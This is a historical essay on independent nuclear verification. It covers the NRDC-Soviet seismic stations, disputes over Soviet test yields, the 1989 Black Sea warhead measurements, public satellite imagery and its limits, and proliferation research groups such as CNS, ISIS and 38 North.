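NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites in Nevada in September 1986. The Reagan administration delayed their visas, then ruled that they could visit the proposed sites only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method that estimates a bomb's yield from the speed of the shock wave in the rock close to it. If they refused, they could stay only seven days. The Soviet government would not let them attend, so the two teams met in California and picked the sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

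Cochran thought the administration was using the visitors for propaganda, since they had no expertise in CORRTEX. The condition arose from an official disagreement. The United States wanted the right to measure large Soviet tests with CORRTEX, but the Soviet Union objected that the results would be unreliable if the host country supplied false information about the rock. In April 1988 NRDC finally completed three stations around the Nevada site.

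Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first Kazakh seismogram on the floor of the House, which then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet halt continued. The measure did not become law. Von Hippel and colleagues believe the project revived support in Congress for a complete ban, which is plausible, though two of the four writers helped arrange the project. Congress legislated an end to American testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

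From 1988 the partners moved the Kazakh stations to other parts of the Soviet Union, and an American university consortium took over the work with US government money. Cochran (1990) notes in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that the two governments later designated three stations in the Soviet Union, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk, for American measurements of Soviet tests. Two of these stations originated in the NRDC project.

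### How large were the Soviet tests?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. By early 1987 neither country had ratified it, but both said they were complying. That March the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The charge depended on how analysts converted the strength of a seismic signal into the yield of a bomb.

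They mainly used body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. Seismologists measure these at many stations and calculate a magnitude, *m*, which rises with the logarithm of the yield, *Y*, in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants have to come from explosions of known yield, and they differ from place to place. Khalturin and colleagues give *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, and *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada.

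A test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk should therefore have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would calculate log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, which gives about 465 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be three times the limit. The National Academies quote slightly different constants, 3.87 and 0.86 for Nevada and 4.45 and 0.77 for Kazakhstan, which give about 420 kilotons.

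An explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, produces a stronger signal at distant stations than one of the same size in Nevada, mainly because of differences in the mantle. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that the upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of body waves passing through it, while the mantle beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less. The harder rock at Semipalatinsk, which people often cite as the cause, matters less.

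American officials knew that such differences existed, and from 1977 they subtracted 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. Evernden and Marsh argued that the right correction for Semipalatinsk was about 0.45. For the largest Soviet tests after 1976, which had magnitudes of around 6.2, subtracting 0.45 instead of 0.2 roughly halves the estimated yield. The table uses Evernden and Marsh's version of the Nevada formula, log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95.

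| Correction subtracted from magnitude 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official US figure from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's figure for Semipalatinsk | 175 kilotons |

Critics of the treaty suspected that officials had chosen the correction to avoid a confrontation. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation complains that the Carter administration introduced it in 1977 "rather than directly challenge the Soviet Union", and that within a year Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit. The table shows about the same excess for a correction of 0.2. The Foundation took this as evidence of renewed cheating, but a correction that was too small would produce the same result.

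There was good evidence that the effect was real. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, where the mantle also absorbs less energy than under Nevada. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, an error that Soviet deception could not explain. Evernden and Marsh also compared body waves with surface waves, which the hot mantle barely affects. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected body-wave yields were three to four times as large as the surface-wave yields, and a correction of about 0.45 made the two agree for Semipalatinsk.

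Even so, their five largest estimates ranged from about 155 to 195 kilotons. A difference of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, and the later Kazakh constants give 185 to 215 kilotons for a magnitude of exactly 6.2. Van der Vink and Paine say the few results above 150 kilotons were within the scatter expected from tests that kept to the limit. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Seismologists could therefore refute the claim that Moscow was testing at double the limit, but they could not show that every test stayed below it.

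Like Cochran, Paine worked for NRDC and had an interest in the outcome, but others without that connection agreed with them. The director of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, told Congress in 1985 that there was no evidence of Soviet cheating. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with compliance. That September the two governments jointly measured a test at Semipalatinsk, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in 1990.

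Evernden helped identify the regional difference in the early 1970s. NRDC's project later offered a more direct way to measure it, by recording Nevada tests of known yield from stations near Semipalatinsk. Cochran said in 1987 that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

Nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships were an obstacle in the arms talks of the late 1980s. They were small, and the nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical. The Soviet government wanted limits on them and said the limits could be verified. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) explains that the US Navy opposed any arrangement that would let Soviet officials inspect its ships or would reveal the presence of warheads, since it refused to confirm or deny that any ship carried them.

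Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test what radiation detectors could do. Soviet scientists disagreed about this. One institute director claimed that instruments could detect a warhead from kilometres away, but a joint study by American and Soviet scientists had put the distance at tens of metres. Cochran (2011) reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Gorbachev ordered the military to provide a real warhead despite strenuous objections from Yuli Khariton, who ran a weapons laboratory. On 5 July 1989, the scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta, which had a single nuclear missile in one of its 16 launch tubes.

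The American team used a detector built around a crystal of very pure germanium. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and germanium measures those energies finely enough to tell one isotope from another. The team placed the detector on the launch tube, about 73 centimetres from the centre of the missile (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990, *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*). It registered 393 gamma rays a second, compared with 36 on the empty tube alongside and 11 on the open deck. The energies matched uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The hosts had allowed ten minutes of recording, with a KGB officer there to enforce the limit, but the Americans got 24 minutes by adding set-up and calibration periods. They estimated that the same equipment could probably have identified the materials from four metres away.

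The Soviet helicopters worked from much farther away. They carried helium-3 tubes to detect the neutrons that some of the plutonium in a warhead emits spontaneously. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes flights past the ship at two distances. The team divided the ship's length into ten zones and counted a detection when the neutron rate in a zone exceeded background by more than three standard deviations.

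| Distance from ship | Neutrons per second above background, missile's zone | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 metres | 6.87 | 2.49 |
| About 76 metres | 2.92 | 2.73 |

The close pass gave a clear result, but the distant one only just crossed the threshold. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a signal of 6.87 at 30 metres should fall to about 1.1 at 76 metres. Chance variation in the count probably helped the distant pass reach the threshold. The designers hoped for a range of 100 to 150 metres, but these figures do little to support that.

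Two other Soviet instruments failed to detect the warhead. One of them, on a vessel alongside, could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel. Scientists from both countries agreed that shielding could hide a warhead, and that one stored near a ship's reactor would be very hard to find.

Belyaev and colleagues also disclosed that the Soviet Navy had used the helicopter system on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, including the aircraft carrier *America*, and had detected nuclear weapons on some of them. The Soviet Navy therefore sometimes had information that the US Navy withheld from the public in the ports its ships visited by refusing to confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons.

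It is less certain whether the measurements revealed anything about the warhead's design. The American team concluded that they did not. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, and Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore had used a library of American designs to work out the warhead's general type. People still refer to the experiment because they have nothing comparable. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026), for example, cites it to explain how one might prove that a satellite carries a warhead.

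### What the scientists could do without permission

Evernden and Marsh could contest the cheating charge without asking either government for access, because seismic stations around the world had recorded the Soviet tests. The Databook likewise required only documents that officials had already made public. Governments could limit this work by releasing less information, but they could not easily stop a particular analyst or dictate what that analyst concluded.

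The Soviet government had to consent to every step of the work in the Soviet Union. NRDC supplied money and skilled people, and was willing to go ahead when the American government was not. Gorbachev let the scientists in because they strengthened his case for a test ban and for limits on naval missiles. His government controlled access to the warhead and how long the detector ran. The United States did not make an American warhead available in return, so the experiment produced no data on American ships.

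It is also hard to credit the experiment with the naval cuts that followed. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, told Cochran that one objection to removing tactical nuclear weapons from ships was that there was no effective way to verify their removal. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would remove them from surface ships anyway, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge within days. Neither pledge included joint verification.

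Visits arranged by a government sometimes produced unflattering evidence. In September 1987 Velikhov arranged for American congressmen and reporters to tour an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outward, and this one did neither. Three years later the Soviet government began to tear it down.

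## Satellite images reach the public, 1986 to 2026

The scientists who recorded explosions in Kazakhstan needed Soviet permission at every step. Satellite images let outsiders examine a foreign nuclear site without its government's permission, if the work was in the open and someone would sell them the images.

Until 1972 only governments had useful pictures of the Soviet Union from orbit. That year NASA launched Landsat 1 and offered its images to the public. The images suited farming and geology better than the study of weapons. NYU Journalism's *BIG PICTURE* gives Landsat 1's ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers, as 80 metres, so even a large factory filled only a few pixels.

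### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing for two days and then issued a statement a few sentences long. Landsat 5, which had 30-metre pixels, passed over on 29 April. The reactor's burning graphite appeared as a bright red spot in an infrared band, according to USGS's *Landsat Played Role in Confirming 1986 Chernobyl Disaster*. The fire was smaller than a pixel, but very hot material can give off enough infrared to outshine everything else in the pixel.

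Earlier images had shown warm water from the reactors flowing into the cooling pond. After the accident the pond was colder, which indicated that the three undamaged reactors had shut down, according to the encyclopedia article *Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident, Detection and Monitoring*. Television stations had the Landsat images only a day after the US government received pictures from its KH-11 spy satellite.

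SPOT, a French commercial satellite that had been in orbit for about two months, provided sharper images within days. Its black-and-white pixels were 10 metres wide, and a picture could cost as little as $400. A US Geological Survey study, *Processing and analysis of commercial satellite image data of the nuclear accident*, found Landsat useful for recording more parts of the spectrum and SPOT for recording finer detail. NOVA's *Spy Photos* reproduces an image that overlays Landsat's red heat spot on SPOT's sharper view of the plant.

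NOVA's *Spy Photos That Made History* says ABC News's use of SPOT was the first time a news organisation independently confirmed a major story with commercial satellite images, and that the Soviets were denying the accident at the time. This slightly overstates ABC's achievement, because Moscow had admitted an accident before either satellite photographed it. The images were more valuable as evidence of its severity, which the Soviet government was still concealing. However, some news organisations misread them and wrongly reported that a second reactor had melted down.

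That October the Los Angeles Times called Chernobyl the first news event covered from space. It expected private companies to take over such satellites from governments, and warned that officials had only begun to consider what this meant for national security and a free press.

### Sharper pictures, and the conditions on them

In 1987 the Soviet agency Soyuzkarta began selling photographs with a resolution of about 5 metres, and by 1992 Russian dealers were selling 2-metre pictures from military satellites. These satellites returned their film to Earth in capsules, so buyers usually had to choose from an archive and could not order a new picture of a particular site at short notice.

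American companies wanted to compete, and in March 1994 President Clinton set the terms. A company could get a licence to build a satellite with very fine resolution and sell its images abroad. In return, it had to keep a record of what it photographed for customers and give the government access to that record. If national security, foreign policy or international obligations required it, the government could order the company to stop photographing an area or stop distributing the pictures, a power called shutter control.

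News organisations disliked this power but did not all reject it. Mark Brender of ABC News told Editor & Publisher that the government should be able to restrict coverage of an area temporarily if there was a direct and immediate threat. He wanted a very high standard so that officials could not use the power on a political whim. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign sellers. For years the limit was 2 metres, a serious handicap for anyone studying Dimona. Regulators relaxed it to 40 centimetres only in 2020.

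In February 1995 Clinton also ordered the release of more than 860,000 old spy photographs, most of them from Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellites. They date from 1960 to 1972, and the best have a resolution of about 2 metres. The US Geological Survey now charges $30 to scan a frame for the first time and then lets everyone download it free. Old pictures are useful because builders often bury a bunker when they finish it, so a photograph from the year of construction may show the size of the hole where a recent one shows only a grassy mound. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes a 1999 Princeton study that used the new range of public sources to estimate how many warheads Russia had, where it stored them and how quickly it was dismantling them.

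Ikonos, which the company Space Imaging launched in September 1999, was the first American satellite to operate successfully under the 1994 policy. It took black-and-white pictures with 1-metre pixels and could photograph the same site about every three days by tilting its camera. Customers paid by the square kilometre and could order a new picture of a place they chose. Independent analysts could now buy images nearly as detailed as some that had been secret a few years earlier.

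In June 2005 Google released Google Earth, a free program that joined satellite and aerial photographs into a globe anyone could search at home. In many places the pixels were smaller than a metre. The pictures were often a year or more old, so they were of little use for following events but very good for learning what a missile base or reactor normally looks like. A later version let users step back through older pictures of the same spot. Hans Kristensen, in *Conference on Using Satellite Imagery to Monitor Nuclear Forces and Proliferators*, notes that all the analysts on his panel had relied on Google Earth and on sharp images donated by two companies, DigitalGlobe and GeoEye. One of the analysts, Tamara Patton, used free software to make three-dimensional models of enrichment plants and reactors in Pakistan and North Korea.

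Governments gave away more recent pictures too. Landsat scenes, which had once cost thousands of dollars each, became free in 2008, and the European Union's Copernicus program later gave away images from its Sentinel satellites. Since 2017 a pair of Sentinel-2 satellites has photographed nearly all land every five days with 10-metre pixels, and the Sentinel-1 radar satellites can make images at night and through cloud. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports the view of Joseph Clark, a journalist at *The Economist*, that careful analysis of Copernicus images can sometimes yield as much information as sharper commercial ones. His newspaper used Copernicus images to check destruction in Ukraine. Such images can show whether a known building has changed, but they don't help identify the equipment beside it.

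The company Planet, which former NASA scientists founded in 2010, launched well over a hundred shoebox-sized satellites. Since 2017 they have photographed most of the world's land nearly every day, with pixels of 3 to 4 metres. Subscribers normally get the pictures within hours, according to ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). With this coverage, analysts can search a whole desert for new construction, as those who found China's missile silo fields in 2021 did, and then order a sharper picture of anything unusual.

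| Satellite | In orbit from | Ground sample distance | Usual time between passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 1984 | 30 m | 16 days |
| SPOT 1 | 1986 | 10 m | 26 days looking straight down, a few days if tilted |
| Ikonos | 1999 | 1 m | About 3 days if tilted |
| Sentinel-2 | 2015 | 10 m | 5 days with two satellites |
| Planet's small satellites | Full coverage from 2017 | 3–4 m | About 1 day |

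### What resolution and revisit time buy

The number of pixels across a round cooling tower is its diameter divided by the image's ground sample distance, and the total number covering the tower rises with the square of the number across. A tower 30 metres in diameter is therefore one pixel across in an image with 30-metre pixels and 100 pixels across in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, which has 10,000 times as many pixels covering the tower.

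| Ground sample distance | Pixels across the tower | Pixels on the tower | What an analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | About 1 | Something may have changed here. The tower probably straddles several pixels and blends into the ground around it. |
| 10 m | 3 | About 7 | An object of roughly this size stands here, and earlier images show when it appeared. It could equally be a storage tank. |
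| 1 m | 30 | About 700 | The object is round and open at the top, and its shadow gives its height. Vapour shows that it is in use. |
| 30 cm | 100 | About 7,900 | Larger pipes, fans and individual vehicles are visible, and the analyst can measure them. |

On level ground, an object's height is the length of its shadow multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. An analyst can calculate that angle from the time and place of the picture. If the sun is at 40 degrees and a tower's shadow is 60 metres long, the tower is 60 × 0.84, or about 50 metres tall. Misjudging the end of the shadow by one pixel changes the answer by less than a metre with 1-metre pixels, but by more than 8 metres with 10-metre pixels.

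The most detailed satellite images can help analysts estimate how much bomb material a reactor makes. The size and number of a cooling tower's fans indicate how much heat it can remove, which limits the power the reactor can sustain. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. At 50 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would make 13.5 kilograms a year, more than enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure. This is an upper estimate, because the operators may run the reactor at half power or have built a larger tower than they needed.

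The time between pictures can matter as much as their sharpness. Suppose workers dig a trench, lay a pipe between two buildings and cover it again within 14 days, in a place where the sky is clear enough for a picture on 40 percent of days. A satellite that returns every 16 days has a 14 in 16 chance of passing over during the work and a 40 percent chance of a clear view if it does, or about 35 percent overall. A satellite that passes daily has a chance above 99.9 percent (1 − 0.6¹⁴) of getting at least one clear picture. Cloudy days tend to come in runs, so the real advantage is smaller, but still large.

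Most satellites with very sharp cameras photograph a narrow strip. Ikonos covered a strip about 11 kilometres wide, compared with 185 for Landsat, so a customer had to know roughly where to point it. Analysts still need tips, old maps, company records or coarser images for this reason before they buy a sharp image.

### Public Eye

John Pike, a space policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, was among the first to use these pictures in public arguments. In the 1990s he ran the Federation's Public Eye program, which studied military sites around the world using declassified Corona photographs and the new commercial images. His staff labelled the buildings and put the pictures on the Federation's website, where readers could compare them with official statements.

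Their best-known case came in January 2000, when Public Eye published Ikonos images of the site from which North Korea had launched a rocket over Japan in August 1998. That launch had become a leading argument for a national missile defence, and Clinton was due to decide later in the year whether to build one. Pike pointed out that the site had no paved roads, railway, permanent fuel storage or housing for a large staff. He concluded that it could not support the series of test flights needed to develop a reliable long-range missile.

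Those who took the threat more seriously replied that the site had been good enough to send a rocket over Japan. They had a point, since a government that mainly wants to frighten its enemies may accept a missile that often fails. Pike had shown that the site was primitive, which was news to most of the public and a useful check on alarming descriptions of the program. But satellite images could not settle the dispute, which was about how much testing North Korea would want before it relied on a missile.

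In March 2000 Public Eye published images of Pakistan's plutonium production reactor at Khushab and a missile base at Sargodha. That spring a dealer in Russian satellite pictures put images of Area 51, the secret US Air Force base in Nevada, on the internet. Pike left at the end of the year to found GlobalSecurity.org, which continued to publish this kind of analysis.

Officials worried mainly that an enemy could use such images to choose targets, while specialists worried that amateurs would misread them. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues warn in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* that even skilled analysts find satellite data difficult to handle and that many non-governmental groups have very small budgets. They regard publishing a faulty conclusion as the greatest risk to such a group, because it damages the credibility of the group and of anyone who relied on it.

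### What an image cannot show

Ordinary satellite cameras cannot show what is inside a building or under a mountain. The BBC's *Satellite images reveal new signs of damage at Iranian nuclear sites* describes images taken in June 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran. They showed damage to access routes and tunnels at the underground enrichment plant at Fordo, and signs that workers were already filling craters at Natanz. They did not show how many centrifuges still worked. A leaked US intelligence document cast doubt on the overall effect of the strikes, and nobody could settle the question from the images.

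Infrared and radar help somewhat. A warm roof or a melted patch of snow may mean that machinery is running underneath, and radar can detect small movements of the ground above a tunnel. According to Ulrich and colleagues, some institutes had begun to use these methods more widely by 2019, but most still relied on ordinary pictures.

It can also be hard to tell what a clearly visible building or vehicle is for. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence analysts treated a type of tanker truck near ammunition bunkers as a sign of chemical weapons. An official commission later found that the trucks could have been there for ordinary reasons, such as fire safety. The analysts had much sharper images than the public did, but their expectations influenced how they interpreted them. Independent analysts risk making the same mistake. When the Institute for Science and International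 Security, a research group in Washington, published the first public images of Natanz in 2002, the large halls under construction were easy to see, but identifying them as an enrichment plant required other evidence.

A government's intentions are even harder to establish. A centrifuge hall looks much the same from above whether the government plans to make reactor fuel or bombs, and the government may not have decided. An analyst can note that a plant is larger than the country's few reactors require, or that the army has put anti-aircraft guns around it. Both are reasons for suspicion, but a government that fears an air attack would also protect a civilian plant.

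Published discoveries also partly reflect where analysts choose to look. The Princeton workshop report argues that most independent work concentrates on countries that already worry the United States and its allies. An image of something unexplained there leads to news stories and calls for an investigation, which raise further questions and prompt more images. Readers may conclude that secrecy alone proves guilt. The report does not show that particular findings were wrong, however, and Public Eye's work on North Korea was meant to calm fears.

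### The terms on which analysts get images

Anyone can download Sentinel images, but satellite companies usually decide who may buy their sharpest images. The Princeton workshop report describes how sellers vet customers for their knowledge, their skills and whether they will use images responsibly. Vetting makes it harder for a hostile buyer to get a picture of an air base, but it also favours established institutes over newcomers in countries where the company has no contacts. Some groups get discounts for non-commercial work, though Ulrich and colleagues note that the licence may limit which images they can publish. When analysts cannot publish an image, readers have to take their conclusion on trust.

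Governments are often the largest customers of satellite image companies, which gives them influence without a formal order. In October 2001, as the United States went to war in Afghanistan, a Pentagon agency paid Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its Ikonos images of the country. This kept the images from everyone else without shutter control. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces that the German interior ministry will get exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who specialises in open satellite data, told Internazionale that image companies are very sensitive to pressure from Washington because the US government is their main customer.

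After war with Iran began in February 2026, Planet delayed its Middle East images, then in April began withholding them indefinitely at the US government's request, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. It later released about 250,000 pictures of some 800 Iranian sites, but Yonhap (2026) reported in July that limits remained on most of the region. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described warnings made that November about the consequences for monitoring Iran's nuclear program. Ballinger said that researchers had lost reliable access to the images they needed, although Iran could still get the pictures it wanted from Chinese satellites.

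## Research centres devoted to proliferation, 1989 to 2010

When sharp commercial satellite images went on sale in 1999, two American research centres already employed people who knew what a nuclear program has to buy and build. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) had developed within a graduate school in Monterey, California. The Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute) was a small independent group in Washington. A third centre, the website 38 North, started in 2010 and soon relied mainly on satellite images of North Korea.

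### Why the centres appeared when they did

In the 1980s most outside experts on nuclear weapons studied the American and Soviet arsenals, and few studied proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. William Potter, who founded the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), trained as a Soviet specialist at the University of Michigan. He recalled in an interview on the Middlebury Institute's website that there were no courses on proliferation he could take at Michigan.

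Iraq's secret program, which inspectors uncovered in 1991, made the subject urgent. Iraq had bought much of its equipment from Western companies, so export records and trade magazines contained clues that safeguards had missed. When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year, it left nuclear weapons in four new states, bomb material in poorly guarded buildings, and weapons scientists who often went unpaid. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for about 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Reporters wanted people who could explain "loose nukes", and Potter says he was one of only three trained Soviet specialists who also knew about proliferation.

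Potter had arrived in Monterey in August 1989, before these crises, so they were not the reason for his centre. They did bring it public attention and a great deal to study.

### CNS: students, languages and a database

The Monterey Institute of International Studies hired Potter to teach and to run a small centre on the Soviet Union. In *20th Anniversary Conference Opening Remarks*, Potter (2009) summed up the attitude of the institute's president, Robert Gard, to anything else Potter wanted to start: "If you can raise the money, do what you think makes the most sense."

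Potter wanted a database of the international nuclear trade. According to *True Detectives* (Dorfman, 2018), the State Department called the idea brilliant but too costly. Potter bought a $400 piece of software and hired three researchers and a programmer. They searched trade publications such as *Nucleonics Week*. Anyone could subscribe for thousands of dollars, but few research libraries did. A single sale of pumps or valves means little, but a series of purchases by one country can suggest what kind of plant it is building.

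Potter had no students who knew the subject, so he began teaching courses on it and hired people from his classes. They learned nuclear technology by building the database. The IAEA became one of its first subscribers. Dorfman writes that Potter's team identified components of the Iraqi and Libyan programs, sometimes before the United Nations or the US government did, "at least publicly". An intelligence agency may have identified them earlier and kept the finding secret.

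CNS also trained foreigners. At a 1990 conference, Potter argued that Soviet nuclear exports were becoming imprudent, partly because the country had so few independent experts. The discussant, Soviet ambassador to the IAEA Roland Timerbaev, agreed. Timerbaev joined CNS the next year, and Potter chose 12 young Soviet journalists, scientists and scholars as visiting fellows. Nine of them still worked in the field in 2009. Training them came closer to Rotblat's proposal than most of what the centres did, because the fellows could go home and study their own governments.

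By January 2009 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies had more than 40 full-time specialists and more than 50 graduate assistants in Monterey, Washington and Almaty. Its five research programs covered chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Outside referees review articles for its journal, *The Nonproliferation Review*, while faster work depends on colleagues with different skills checking one another.

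Dave Schmerler, Catherine Dill and Melissa Hanham examined a North Korean film of a missile launch from a submarine. Schmerler matched the mountains in the background to Google Earth and recognised part of the footage from a film of a 2014 test. Dill ran the film's three views of the launch side by side and found that one was a cropped mirror image of another. Hanham noticed flames engulfing the missile in the last frames of the longest clip. They then compared the film with footage of an old Soviet launch of a similar missile, which showed no explosion, and concluded that the North Korean test had failed. The whole North Korea team had fewer than ten experts when Dorfman visited in 2018.

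### The Institute: numbers and short reports

David Albright founded the Institute for Science and International Security in 1993. He had master's degrees in physics and mathematics and had worked at the Federation of American Scientists and at Princeton, according to the Institute's *Biography of David Albright*. In 1992 he and his colleagues Frans Berkhout and William Walker published a world inventory of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The book resembled NRDC's warhead counts but covered the material a country could turn into bombs.

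The Institute's reports often estimate how much bomb material a plant could make. In November 2010, for example, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon. They said it held 2,000 centrifuges with a combined capacity of 8,000 separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. Making one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The hall could therefore make about 41 kilograms a year (8,000 ÷ 193), or roughly one and a half bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure. It would make proportionally less if the machines ran below their stated capacity, and no bomb material if the plant made only reactor fuel, as the officials said.

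Albright also had unusual access to inspectors. From 1992 to 1997 he worked with the Action Team, the IAEA group that investigated Iraq, mostly analysing Iraqi documents and purchases. In June 1996 he went on an inspection and questioned people from Iraq's former enrichment program. Journalists have often called him a former UN inspector since then. Scott Ritter, a former inspector himself, objected to this in Truthdig's *The Nuclear Expert Who Never Was*, writing that Albright's name had never come up during his own work with the Action Team. Lewis (2008) posted a reply from the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who thought Ritter was "way off base". Lewis added that he too would choose Albright for help with a technical problem. One inspection is a weak basis for calling Albright a former inspector, but his technical reputation does not depend on that description.

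The Institute is not part of a university or think tank. Albright directs its projects, leads its fundraising and chairs its board, so anyone who reviews its work before publication answers to him. It typically publishes short reports with annotated images, each on one site or question. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) is also credited to "the Good ISIS Team", a joke about the armed group that later took the same initials. Albright also briefs officials and testifies to Congress, but most readers learn of his findings through the press.

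The Institute often openly states its doubts in its reports. In November 2025 it described a shape about 36 metres long and 12 metres across at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, as "maybe" a vessel for containing high explosives. Ynetnews' *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying strategic sites amid US tensions* quotes the Institute's caution that such vessels are critical to nuclear weapons development but also have many uses in conventional weapons work.

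Gary Milhollin, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, founded the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control in 1986, before either centre existed. He investigated illicit trade, including shipments of Norwegian heavy water that ended up in India. (Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium.) The project later compiled the *Risk Report*, a database of companies and people with suspected links to weapons programs, for export officials and companies deciding whether to approve a particular sale. Potter's database, by contrast, helped researchers understand the nuclear trade.

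### 38 North: one country, year after year

Joel Wit came to work on North Korea through diplomacy. He advised the chief American negotiator from 1993 to 1995, according to the Stimson Center (2018), and then coordinated US policy on the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Jenny Town became interested in North Korea in the mid-1990s while studying in Seoul, when news arrived of a famine in the North and the people around her assumed it was a trick.

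In 2010 they started 38 North at the US-Korea Institute, part of Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington, where Town was assistant director. They moved it to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in June 2018. Town told ACI, an index of scholarly blogs, that a small staff runs the site and more than 50 outside contributors have written for it, including former negotiators, intelligence officials and aid workers. She writes for specialists in government, universities, the armed forces and think tanks. Every article goes through review and editing, so 38 North is not always the first to publish.

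38 North started with essays and added satellite images in 2011. In March 2012 its analysts saw signs of launch preparations at Sohae, including the delivery of rocket stages by train. North Korea launched a rocket there the next month. Town says the article on the preparations made 38 North known around the world almost overnight.

### A Yongbyon report from start to finish

Town told The World (2019), a public radio program, that her team looks through new pictures of North Korean nuclear and missile sites most mornings. Cloud limits which pictures they can use, especially during the monsoon. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), by Peter Makowsky, Jack Liu and Iliana Ragnone, appeared on 21 November and relied mainly on Airbus images from 22 October and 13 November. Because their imagery of the reprocessing plant was inconsistent, they could tell only that smoke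 from its heating station had stopped some time after June.

They then compared the new images with older ones. The busiest part of the complex was a building site that had been empty ground and an old shed a year earlier. The table combines their dates with those in 38 North's June report on Yongbyon.

| Image date | What the analysts saw |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | Two groups of holes in a grid, with an old building between them |
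| Late January 2025 | The old building gone, so that the holes formed one grid, and a security wall going up |
| 30 March | Pillars and roof trusses in place |
| 10 April | A roof over the central hall |
| 26 May | The exterior complete |
| September to October | Six possible heat exchangers along the southeast side |

The building's floor plan, a large central hall with offices around it, was visible only briefly, because the roof had covered it by June.

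The analysts inferred the building's purpose from several features. At about 120 by 47 metres, it is nearly the same size as a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, which is about 116 by 47. The two also have similar layouts and security. The pillars probably support a suspended floor, which would protect centrifuges from vibration, and heat exchangers would cool the machines, though ordinary factories use heat exchangers too. But Kangson was itself only a suspected plant, and the June report acknowledged that the new building differs from the known enrichment plant at Yongbyon. CSIS, another Washington think tank, also judged in *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* that the building was probably for enrichment. CSIS also relied on pictures of the outside, so its agreement adds less support than a judgement based on different evidence would.

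The analysts gave alternative explanations for several smaller changes. New openings in the roof of a chemical building could mean that workers were refurbishing it or taking it apart. About 80 pipes by the river might be piles for a dam. The analysts suggested no other use for the large new building, although that is where readers would most want an alternative explanation.

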